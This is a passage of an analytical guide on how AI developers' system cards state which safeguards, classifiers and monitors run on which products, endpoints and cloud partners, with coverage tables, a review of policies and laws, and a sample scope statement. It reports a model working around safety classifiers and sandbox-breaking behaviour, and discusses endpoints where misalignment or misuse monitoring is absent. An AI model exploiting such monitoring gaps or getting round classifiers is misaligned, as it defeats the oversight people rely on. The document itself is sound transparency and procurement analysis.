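The word "surfaces" can mislead a buyer who searches the same card for it. Under the heading "Robustness across different surfaces", the card gives results for coding, computer use and browser use, which are kinds of work an agent does rather than routes by which a customer gets the model. A good coding score doesn't establish whether the agent was running in Anthropic's own coding tool or someone else's.

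### Which classifiers, and around which model?

The 2025 reports are unusually frank about configuration. The largest body of evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who managed the first question, only four answered all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average. Those results look strong, but they don't describe the product that customers got:

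- The challenge used earlier classifiers. Anthropic warned that the deployed ones were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust.
- The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the deployed classifiers began with biological weapons alone.
- In a later test on biology questions with newer classifiers, which blocked 99.7% of disguised attempts, the answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not from Opus 4.
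- A trial of the bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find ways past the safeguards) put the new classifiers around Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A classifier that works for one model will probably work fairly well for the next, since it reads text. But none of these three tests scored Opus 4 with its launch classifiers. Readers can list the differences because Anthropic discloses each one.

### Anthropic's cards in 2026

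Anthropic tends to describe a new model's safeguards by comparing them with an older model's. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September says that Opus 5.5 has "the same expanded biological safeguards" as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, that its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, and that they are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. None of these three comparisons mentions a product or an endpoint.

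A customer therefore needs the Fable 5 card for biology, the Opus 5 card for what the cyber classifiers block and the Fable 5.1 card for how hard they are to evade. The earlier cards also refer back to older models. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model has the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. In the June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the cyber safeguards only "similar" to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which leaves a reader to guess what changed.

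These references obscure the fact that Opus 5 had the ordinary ASL-3 protections for biology, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded ones, which also restrict dual-use research. A vaccine company that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 for the better performance may find that the new model won't do work that the old one did, even though the version number suggests a small upgrade.

The launch page is vaguer than the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as coming with the safeguards developed for "our most capable models". That fits biology, but it fits cybersecurity less well, because the policy there is the one for Opus 5, which Anthropic had ranked as no more capable overall than Fable 5. As with OpenAI's summary of the Astra card, the broad sentence helps readers find what to look up, but the narrower one should decide the mark.

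Anthropic lists surfaces in one place, its Transparency Hub, which summarises each model in a table. The "Access Surfaces" row for Claude Opus 4.7 contains claude.ai, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), the API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure. This is the best answer to the first question from any of these developers, and a buyer can copy it into the column headings of her table. However, the row only lists where the model is sold and doesn't show which safeguards run on each route. A copy of the page also has a "last updated" date of 20 February 2026, two months before Opus 4.7 came out, so that date doesn't show how current the row is.

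Anthropic sometimes limits a safeguard by type of customer instead. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the Opus 5 card on cyber safeguards "for the default user". That phrase covers ordinary customers and excludes vetted ones. It presumably also covers ordinary customers on a partner's cloud, but the wording leaves this unclear.

### Requests that a different model answers

OpenAI's misuse monitor blocks answers it flags, whereas Fable's classifiers send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. This handoff affects the third question, about separating refusals from classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it happens in under 5% of sessions on average and warns that the safeguards will sometimes catch harmless requests.

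At least two sets of trained refusals can apply to a Fable customer's requests, and the classifier decides which one does. With Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, there are three. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. A reader who wants to know how Fable 5.2 treats a borderline biology question therefore needs the Opus 5 card.

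This also changes what a capability score means. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 scored about as well as the less restricted Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. Neither comparison is safe to rely on for a product or endpoint that lacks the switch to Opus, because a request might fail or the stronger model might answer it.

Opus 5.5 works in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. "Most" may be too strong, because Anthropic says it has kept the Opus 5 policy, which allows people to look for flaws in source code. Still, this routing helps explain an odd result in the card. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it runs for customers. In those tests, Opus 5.5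 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models compared, and refused malicious requests least often.

Classifiers step in first for a normal customer, so both halves of that result would apply only on a route without them. The quality of Anthropic's classifiers therefore matters more for Opus 5.5 than the quality of the model's refusals, and a buyer on a partner's cloud has more reason than with earlier models to ask whether the classifiers run there.

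### A fix for one product, and a safeguard for new accounts

Some of the most useful scope statements in Anthropic's documents appear in passing and are about ordinary customers. In the summary of the June card, Anthropic says its new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room to improve on child safety. It says these problems were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt" and that it was working on a training fix for future models.

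A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator gives the model before a conversation starts. Anthropic made this fix by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. A hospital running a patient-support chat on the API that month would have had the worse behaviour without the fix, unless its own system prompt happened to address the same problem. In a coverage table, the row for this fix should read "stated" for claude.ai and "not stated" elsewhere, and the hospital should treat "not stated" as a warning. Searching for "exclude" or "except" would not have found the sentence about this fix, so it is better to search for product names.

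Coverage can also depend on when an account was created. Opus 5.5 came with a safeguard called preserved thinking, which stops API users from editing what Claude wrote earlier in a conversation. It is meant to make it harder to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Help Net Security reports that it applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so two customers using the same endpoint can face different restrictions. A buyer may not care about this safeguard, since it protects Anthropic more than the customer. But the five questions don't cover this condition, so the table needs a note for the date on which the customer signed up.

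The same release added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, so it can prevent a deletion. The misalignment monitor on Astra, by contrast, works alongside the agent and may step in after the harm. Help Net Security doesn't name the products that have the classifier, so a firm that builds its own coding agent on the API shouldn't assume that the classifier covers its agent.

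### Numbers from three apps

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it reported that the model's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's and claimed they were just as robust. According to Help Net Security, the 55% figure comes from early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, three of Anthropic's own products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

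The average depends on the mix of subjects. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, the figures imply that about three quarters of those on Fable 5.1 in these apps were for cybersecurity. A biology company would see an improvement nearer 40%. The test didn't cover traffic through the API or a partner's cloud, which has its own mix.

BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports the 55% figure without naming the three products, soon after saying that Fable 5.2 is also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A reader would naturally apply the figure to all of them. The article also says Anthropic cut "unnecessary" blocks by 55%, while Help Net Security describes fewer blocks of any kind. These claims differ because some of the blocks that disappeared may have been correct.

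On the fifth question, Anthropic mostly keeps its promise to name the tested configuration in each section of the Fable 5.1 card. But outside testers may have used a different version. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of the underlying model. That version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He also quotes a passage on a planning exercise in which some teams had operational problems caused by particular product surfaces and tools, not necessarily by the model. Results like these are evidence about the model family, and a buyer should be cautious about applying them to the product she bought.

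### Risk Reports

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess all its models together and follow a different schedule from its system cards. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models and actions up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The system card for each of those models explains whether the assessment has changed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes the company's own use of its models from its customers' use. It argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models used inside the company is, for most reversible threats, "likely to be mitigated". Anthropic considers harm from outside use less likely to arise, but its mitigation only "somewhat likely". The report's long appendix on monitoring covers automated review, sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) and blocking classifiers, but the appendix's title limits it to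 internal usage.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored. This finding covers use of the model by Anthropic's own staff. It is evidence that the monitor works and that the model sometimes misbehaves, but a customer running Claude agents overnight can't infer from it that anyone is monitoring those agents. OpenAI does claim to monitor customers' agents for this behavior on named surfaces, with stated limits for Chat Completions and stateless requests. A buyer who is concerned about runaway agents should ask Anthropic about this difference.

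### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's developer documentation is worth checking along with its model card and Frontier Safety Framework report, because API customers can adjust some of the safety filters.

The second question is harder to answer with a yes when customers can adjust the filter. Google could run its filters on every API request, but they would have little effect on an app if the software company that makes it chose the weakest setting. The answer should be marked "conditional" because it depends on that company's code, as it did with the safety identifier for GPT-5. The hospital's purchasing manager should ask for the settings and find out whether the adjustable filters are the same ones Google relies on in its Frontier Safety Framework report. Developers tend to run separate systems for ordinary offensive content and for weapons, so turning down the first may not affect the second.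 If Google reports a test score, the filter setting used in the test is part of the configuration.

As Samadi describes it, Meta's report on Muse Spark has the narrowest scope in this comparison, because its conclusion on risk covers only Meta's assistant, Meta AI. That conclusion doesn't extend to customers who use Muse Spark through an API or inside another company's app, so each of those routes needs its own argument. Readers should check Meta's own wording before relying on Samadi's account, and should look for a new conclusion in the documents for each later Muse model.

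The newest Grok card is the starting point for xAI. Grok is available inside the social network X, in its own app and through an API, so the card needs at least three columns. Useful search terms are "filter", "API", "web" and "app". If xAI reports separate results for the API and for its consumer products, those results supply some of the entries. If it describes a filter without naming a product, the entry is "not stated", as it would be for OpenAI.

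### An open-weight release

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the simplest case, because anyone can download them. OpenAI calls their document "a model card, rather than a system card", which implies that it covers only the weights. OpenAI's misuse monitor, account bans and identity checks don't apply to downloaded copies, because OpenAI never sees the requests sent to them.

A coverage table for gpt-oss therefore has one column for each company that runs it, and OpenAI's documents fill in only the row for trained behaviour. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers flag for all OpenAI models except the gpt-oss family. The retention rule that covers Astra therefore doesn't apply to a customer who picks gpt-oss on Bedrock because it is cheap and has OpenAI's name on it, though AWS's general checks for abuse may still apply.

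When a software company says its product "uses an OpenAI model", a buyer may not know which model or safeguards that means. The product could use Astra through OpenAI's API, where it's debatable which safeguards in OpenAI's card apply, or gpt-oss on a rented server with no filter.

### The table

Each row covers the documents named in its first column. The entries for OpenAI come from the Astra card and launch page.

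| Developer and documents | Lists surfaces? | States where classifiers run? | Separates refusals from classifiers? | Names exclusions? | States what it tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, on the launch page; the card names three for the misalignment monitor | Misuse monitor "for all conversations", with no products named | Yes | Yes: Chat Completions, and no automatic stop for stateless requests | Mostly; SecureBio's "safeguard configuration" is unexplained |
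| Anthropic, ASL-3 reports (2025) | Refers to "environments" without naming them in its list of measures | "Consistent across environments", with the evidence withheld | Yes | Yes: vetted users | Yes, including how the tested classifiers differed |
| Anthropic, cards and hub (2026) | Yes, in the hub, for Opus 4.7 | Mostly by comparison with other models | Yes | In part: vetted users, and a self-harm fix made only on claude.ai | Yes, section by section |
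| Google, Gemini | | Conditional: API customers can adjust some filters | | | |
| Meta, Muse Spark | One product, Meta AI, in its conclusion on risk | | | | |
| xAI, Grok | | | | | |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | None: anyone can run it | None come with the weights | Yes | Yes: others may need to add safeguards | |

Some of these differences are about disclosure. Anthropic may run the same classifiers on Bedrock as on claude.ai, as it claimed to do in 2025, and not repeat the claim in each new card. It also tends to describe safeguards by comparison, and two such descriptions could refer to identical classifiers. OpenAI's "all conversations" might or might not include cloud platforms. In each case, the developer could change the table cell by clarifying its coverage, without changing any software.

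Other differences probably reflect real coverage:

- Nothing around gpt-oss protects a customer unless its host adds it.
- OpenAI doesn't monitor Astra for misalignment on Chat Completions, and gives a technical reason.
- Fable hands a blocked request to a weaker model, while OpenAI's monitor withholds the answer.
- Opus 5.5 has stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5, by Anthropic's own description.
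- API customers got the June model without the instructions that repaired its handling of self-harm on claude.ai.

Meta's claims may cover a single product because it offered Muse Spark nowhere else at the time, or because it assessed only the route it cared about most.

Ranking the companies by their number of yeses would be misleading. OpenAI gets a yes in the fourth column because it has a gap and discloses it. A developer that has the same gap but doesn't mention it gets a blank or a no, and so does a developer with no gap. In the second column, "consistent across environments" is a better answer than "all conversations", but an outsider can't check either claim.

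The same caution applies to scores that other people publish. Before using one, a buyer should find out which documents the scorers read and when, whether they scored the company or a particular model, and whether a vague claim earns the same point as a precise one. A company can score well on general openness without saying where its classifiers run. Commentary by a careful reader may be more useful than a score. In his post on Fable and Mythos 5.2, thezvi goes through the card chapter by chapter and disputes some of Anthropic's conclusions, including its judgement of how much the model speeds up AI research. But he focuses on what is new in each card, so he may pass over a safeguard that Anthropic has carried forward unchanged. He also calls the model Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters, so a buyer of Fable has to check which version each remark is about.

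## What policies and laws require a card to say, and how to write a scope statement

Many cells in the tables so far are marked "not stated", and in most of those cases the developer probably broke no rule. The rules that apply to a card come from the developer's own safety policy, a European code of practice, and state law in California and soon New York. They require a developer to assess its models and, for the most part, to publish something about their safeguards, but none clearly requires it to publish which safeguards run on which surface.

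### The developers' own policies

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong enough safeguards against misuse before "external deployment" of a "covered system" that reaches the High level in biology. ChatGPT, the API and Amazon Bedrock are all external, so OpenAI has a reason to protect each. But the framework treats external deployment as a single category, so OpenAI can comply without listing surfaces. OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards for models past the High threshold, though it may summarise or redact that information.

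The framework covers misalignment in less detail. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, but that requirement doesn't mention customers. OpenAI committed in 2025 to halt development at the Critical level, which Astra has since reached, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for Astra must be able to detect and contain seriously harmful misaligned actions quickly, in external deployment as well as internal development. It's hard to see how they could do this for stateless API requests, where OpenAI can't stop the agent. OpenAI may have decided that Astra's training makes up for this, but it doesn't explain how the standard applies to each interface.

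OpenAI may also have replaced these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so it is worth checking for a later version before quoting version 2.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to requiring coverage by surface. Its requirement to document safeguards on partners' systems led to the "consistent across environments" claim. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, has no such requirement.

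Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing each model's safeguards as of a certain date. Anthropic promises to keep to that description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. If it removed a classifier from one endpoint in September, customers might not find out until winter, or at all if Anthropic didn't consider the change noteworthy.

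The phrase "product surfaces" appears in the policy, in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that people's use of those surfaces won't make them much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A good argument would have to consider each surface, including the weakest. But the recommendations don't require a published list, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them on its own.

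An older plan was more specific. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it intended to build and named Claude.ai and its API as places that would get the standard set. The description is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the plan non-binding and listed "cross-platform consistency" among the things that needed more research.

The third version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds of dangerous ability. Before Google releases a model that reaches one, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The review covers the deployment as a whole, and Google doesn't commit to publishing a breakdown by product.

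### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report includes details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

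The insurance buyer couldn't fill in any column of her coverage table from this list, because the restrictions on it are about what customers may do with the model and nothing on it concerns where the safeguards run. A TensorFeed post for agent builders calls this "procurement-grade documentation", which is too generous. The duty to report also arises with a new or modified model, so a developer that adds a cloud partner a month later apparently doesn't need a new report.

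SB 53 affects scope more through its rule on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own published framework. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces the rule, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

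If a developer writes that its biology classifiers run on all API traffic, and its staff know that they don't run on one endpoint, that could well be a violation. A false claim about break reminders for teenagers probably wouldn't be, because the Act is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. That definition is still much broader than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

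The rule may also encourage vagueness, because an author who is worried about it can make claims that are harder to disprove, such as ones that say "most."

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's Act and the European code, according to its May announcement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI writes there that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and deployment, taking into account its "release and distribution strategy". Readers can therefore expect safeguards to differ between routes, but the document doesn't list the differences. OpenAI also documents its justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Customers would find those conditions useful, since a new cloud partner might be one. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate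 documents, so a reader shouldn't treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal statement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a coverage table. Under its safety chapter, a developer that signs must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report before putting one of the most powerful models on the market. The report must describe the versions of the model that the developer offers or plans to offer, including how their safeguards and risks differ.

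Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would presumably count as two versions, since their safeguards differ. Astra on the Responses API and Astra on Chat Completions might not, because the Code refers to versions and a developer could reasonably argue that these are two ways to access the same one.

Either way, the customer doesn't see the report. The Code requires a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary only has to describe the safeguards at a high level. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI publishes its Model Reports, but it probably means summaries. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and that OpenAI must revise a report if new integrations increase the risk. A new product could therefore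 lead to an update that goes only to the regulator.

METR (2025) has written an example framework for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Its outline puts the contents of model reports and public documentation under separate headings. Buyers should also keep the two apart, because a developer may report something to the EU without making it public.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can do so in its own way.

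New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it mainly adds faster reporting of safety incidents and a new state office to oversee developers. It is unlikely to fill any empty cells in a table of the products and endpoints that a card's safeguard claims cover.

| Rule | What the safeguards are tied to | What the public gets | What the public doesn't get |
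|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A system and its external deployment | Information on safeguards past the High level, possibly shortened | The full internal safeguards report |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Each model, on a given date | A Risk Report, with a notice of each redaction | The redacted parts, which at least 200 employees can read |
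| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | A model at a critical capability level, and its deployment | Reports such as the one on Gemini 3 Pro | The full safety case |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A model and its versions | A summary, where necessary | The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | A transparency report, often inside the system card | Summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the state's emergency office |

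### Writing a scope statement

The rules leave this open, so it is up to a card's author to write a scope statement, a short passage that lists which safeguards apply on which surfaces. Ideally, it goes beside the card's summary. Writing one takes six steps, and most of the work is collecting facts that different teams in the company already have.

1. **List the surfaces.** Start from what the company sells: the price list, the list of endpoints in the developer documentation, and the contracts with cloud partners. The safety team's own list may be out of date. Products that other companies build on the API don't need their own columns, but the statement should tell their customers which column to read.
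2. **Name the safeguards on each surface.** Ask the team that runs the servers, and don't copy from the previous card. Record separately whether a monitor runs and whether it can block anything. Give the type of harm too.
3. **State the exclusions, with reasons.** Readers can check a reason, as they can with the one OpenAI gives for leaving Chat Completions out of Astra's misalignment monitoring. If the reason is that nobody has built the safeguard yet, the author should write that.
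4. **Name the tested configuration beside each score.** This can be very short. Under a chart of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI noted that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Under another test it noted that the safeguards were in observation-only mode, which means they could watch but not act.
5. **Date the statement.** Give the day on which somebody last checked it, which may be later than the card's publication date, and log every change.
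6. **Say who answers for cloud partners.** The developer may run the safeguard itself, the partner may run the developer's safeguard, or the partner may rely entirely on its own. The author should say which of these applies and whom the customer should ask. At Anthropic, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, already reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships against the company's policy. Someone in that job would be well placed to approve this part.

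### A vague claim, rewritten

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes monitoring across "most" internal and external deployment settings. OpenAI is honest in admitting that there are gaps, but a customer can't tell whether she is in one. She also can't tell what OpenAI is counting, which matters because four settings out of five could carry nearly all of a company's traffic or very little of it.

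To see what a better version would look like, imagine a developer called Larkfield that is about to release a model called Heron 2. The first draft of its card reads: "Real-time monitoring protects users across most Heron 2 deployments." The author has to find out which monitor this means, whether "protects" means that it blocks anything, and which deployments are missing. After a few days of asking colleagues, she replaces the sentence with this:

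> **Scope of safeguards for Heron 2, checked on 2 November 2026.** We offer Heron 2 in the Heron app, through the Messages and Batch endpoints of our API, and on Pellworth Cloud. The model's trained refusals apply on all four. Our misuse monitor checks every request on all four for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Pellworth runs the monitor on its own servers, and we last checked on 28 October that it was working there. The monitor withholds flagged answers, with two exceptions. Messages customers who stream may see part of an answer first, and Pellworth customers can choose to log flagged answers without blocking them. Our misalignment monitor covers the Heron app, and the Messages endpoint if the customer sends a session ID. It doesn't cover Batch, where Heron 2 can't use tools, or Pellworth Cloud, where we haven't built it. Our staff can review flagged text unless the customer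 has Zero Data Retention or uses Pellworth. We can ban individual users in the app, and on our API if the customer sends user IDs, but we haven't agreed with Pellworth how to do this there. About 40 vetted security companies have access to a version on our API that blocks fewer cyber requests. We measured this card's biology block rate on the Messages endpoint without streaming. Pellworth handles questions about its own service.

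The coverage table follows directly from the statement.

| Claim | Heron app | Messages endpoint | Batch endpoint | Pellworth Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Misuse monitor runs | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated; Pellworth runs it |
| Misuse monitor withholds flagged answers | Stated | Conditional: not always with streaming | Stated | Conditional on the customer's setting |
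| Misalignment monitor runs | Stated | Conditional on a session ID | Excluded: no tools there | Excluded: not built |
| Larkfield's staff can review flagged text | Stated | Conditional: not with Zero Data Retention | Conditional: not with Zero Data Retention | Excluded |
| Larkfield can ban one end user | Stated | Conditional on user IDs | Conditional on user IDs | Not stated: no agreement yet |
| Larkfield measured the block rate here | Excluded | Stated, without streaming | Excluded | Excluded |

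A buyer working from someone else's card has to write "not stated" whenever she can't tell. Larkfield's author can get the answers from colleagues, so she needs to write it only once, for something the two companies haven't settled.

The statement makes Heron 2 look worse than the first draft did. It also shows Larkfield that it has never measured its block rate on Pellworth Cloud, where customers can turn the blocking off, a gap the company is better off noticing before a customer does.

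### Objections to publishing this much

The most serious objection to listing exclusions is that the list also helps attackers. If a card says that one endpoint has no misuse monitor, anyone who wants help with a pathogen knows which endpoint to use. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold some details of their safeguards for similar reasons, and SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets.

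This justifies leaving out how a classifier works, the score that triggers it, the exact topics it looks for and how many alerts lead to a ban. It can also justify a delay. For example, a company that discovers its monitor is down on one endpoint should fix it before telling the public.

The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for hiding a permanent gap in safeguards than a temporary one. Attackers can find the gap by trying each endpoint, while an honest customer who does the same risks losing her account. If a gap is too dangerous to publish, the developer should probably close it or keep the model off that product or endpoint.

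The objection hardly applies to a misalignment monitor, because that monitor is meant to catch the model misbehaving, and the model usually doesn't choose which endpoint it runs on. OpenAI disclosed gaps in Astra's misalignment monitoring, on Chat Completions and for stateless requests, even though it had just rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. So disclosure is possible even for a very capable model. But OpenAI has published no similar exclusion for the misuse monitor, perhaps because there are none, so Astra is a precedent only for disclosing gaps in misalignment monitoring.

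An author who withholds something can say so. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the nature of its redactions and the reason for them, as far as safety allows, and to keep the full text for five years. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports, usually with a short reason. In some cases it also has outside reviewers read the redacted material and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. A cell that reads "not stated: withheld for security reasons" is more useful to a buyer than a blank, because she then knows that asking again won't help and that she should plan without the safeguard.

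Developers can keep the table up to date, though some may object that coverage changes too often to publish. OpenAI added GPT-5.5 to its API a day after launch, and dots to the Astra card within a month. These quick changes are a good reason to put the table on a web page instead of in a PDF, and to promise only that it was correct on a stated date. OpenAI already logs changes to the Astra card, and Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is about twenty pages long, between February and July 2026, with a change log for all of them. A company that can do this can also maintain a table with seven rows.

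The objection about cloud partners is partly right. Larkfield can't vouch for Pellworth's own filters and may not know about a change Pellworth made yesterday, so it can leave those filters to Pellworth's documents. But Larkfield does know whether it gave Pellworth the monitor and whether the contract requires Pellworth to run it. Developers also have some power over what their partners do. OpenAI, for example, required AWS to keep flagged traffic from its models.

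If the contract is confidential, Larkfield can ask Pellworth to agree to one public sentence. If Pellworth refuses, the author can write that Larkfield doesn't publish what runs there. Anthropic's 2025 report gave its conclusion without the evidence, which was still more useful to a buyer than saying nothing.

The last objection is that cards are already too long and few people will read another table. But Larkfield's statement and table fit on about a page and replace several paragraphs that readers would otherwise have to compare. An author could reasonably shorten them by moving the reasons and test settings to the safeguards chapter and merging the columns for surfaces with identical coverage. If they are still too long for the summary, it should at least include one sentence, because some people read nothing else: "Coverage differs between our app, our API and our cloud partners; see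 the table."
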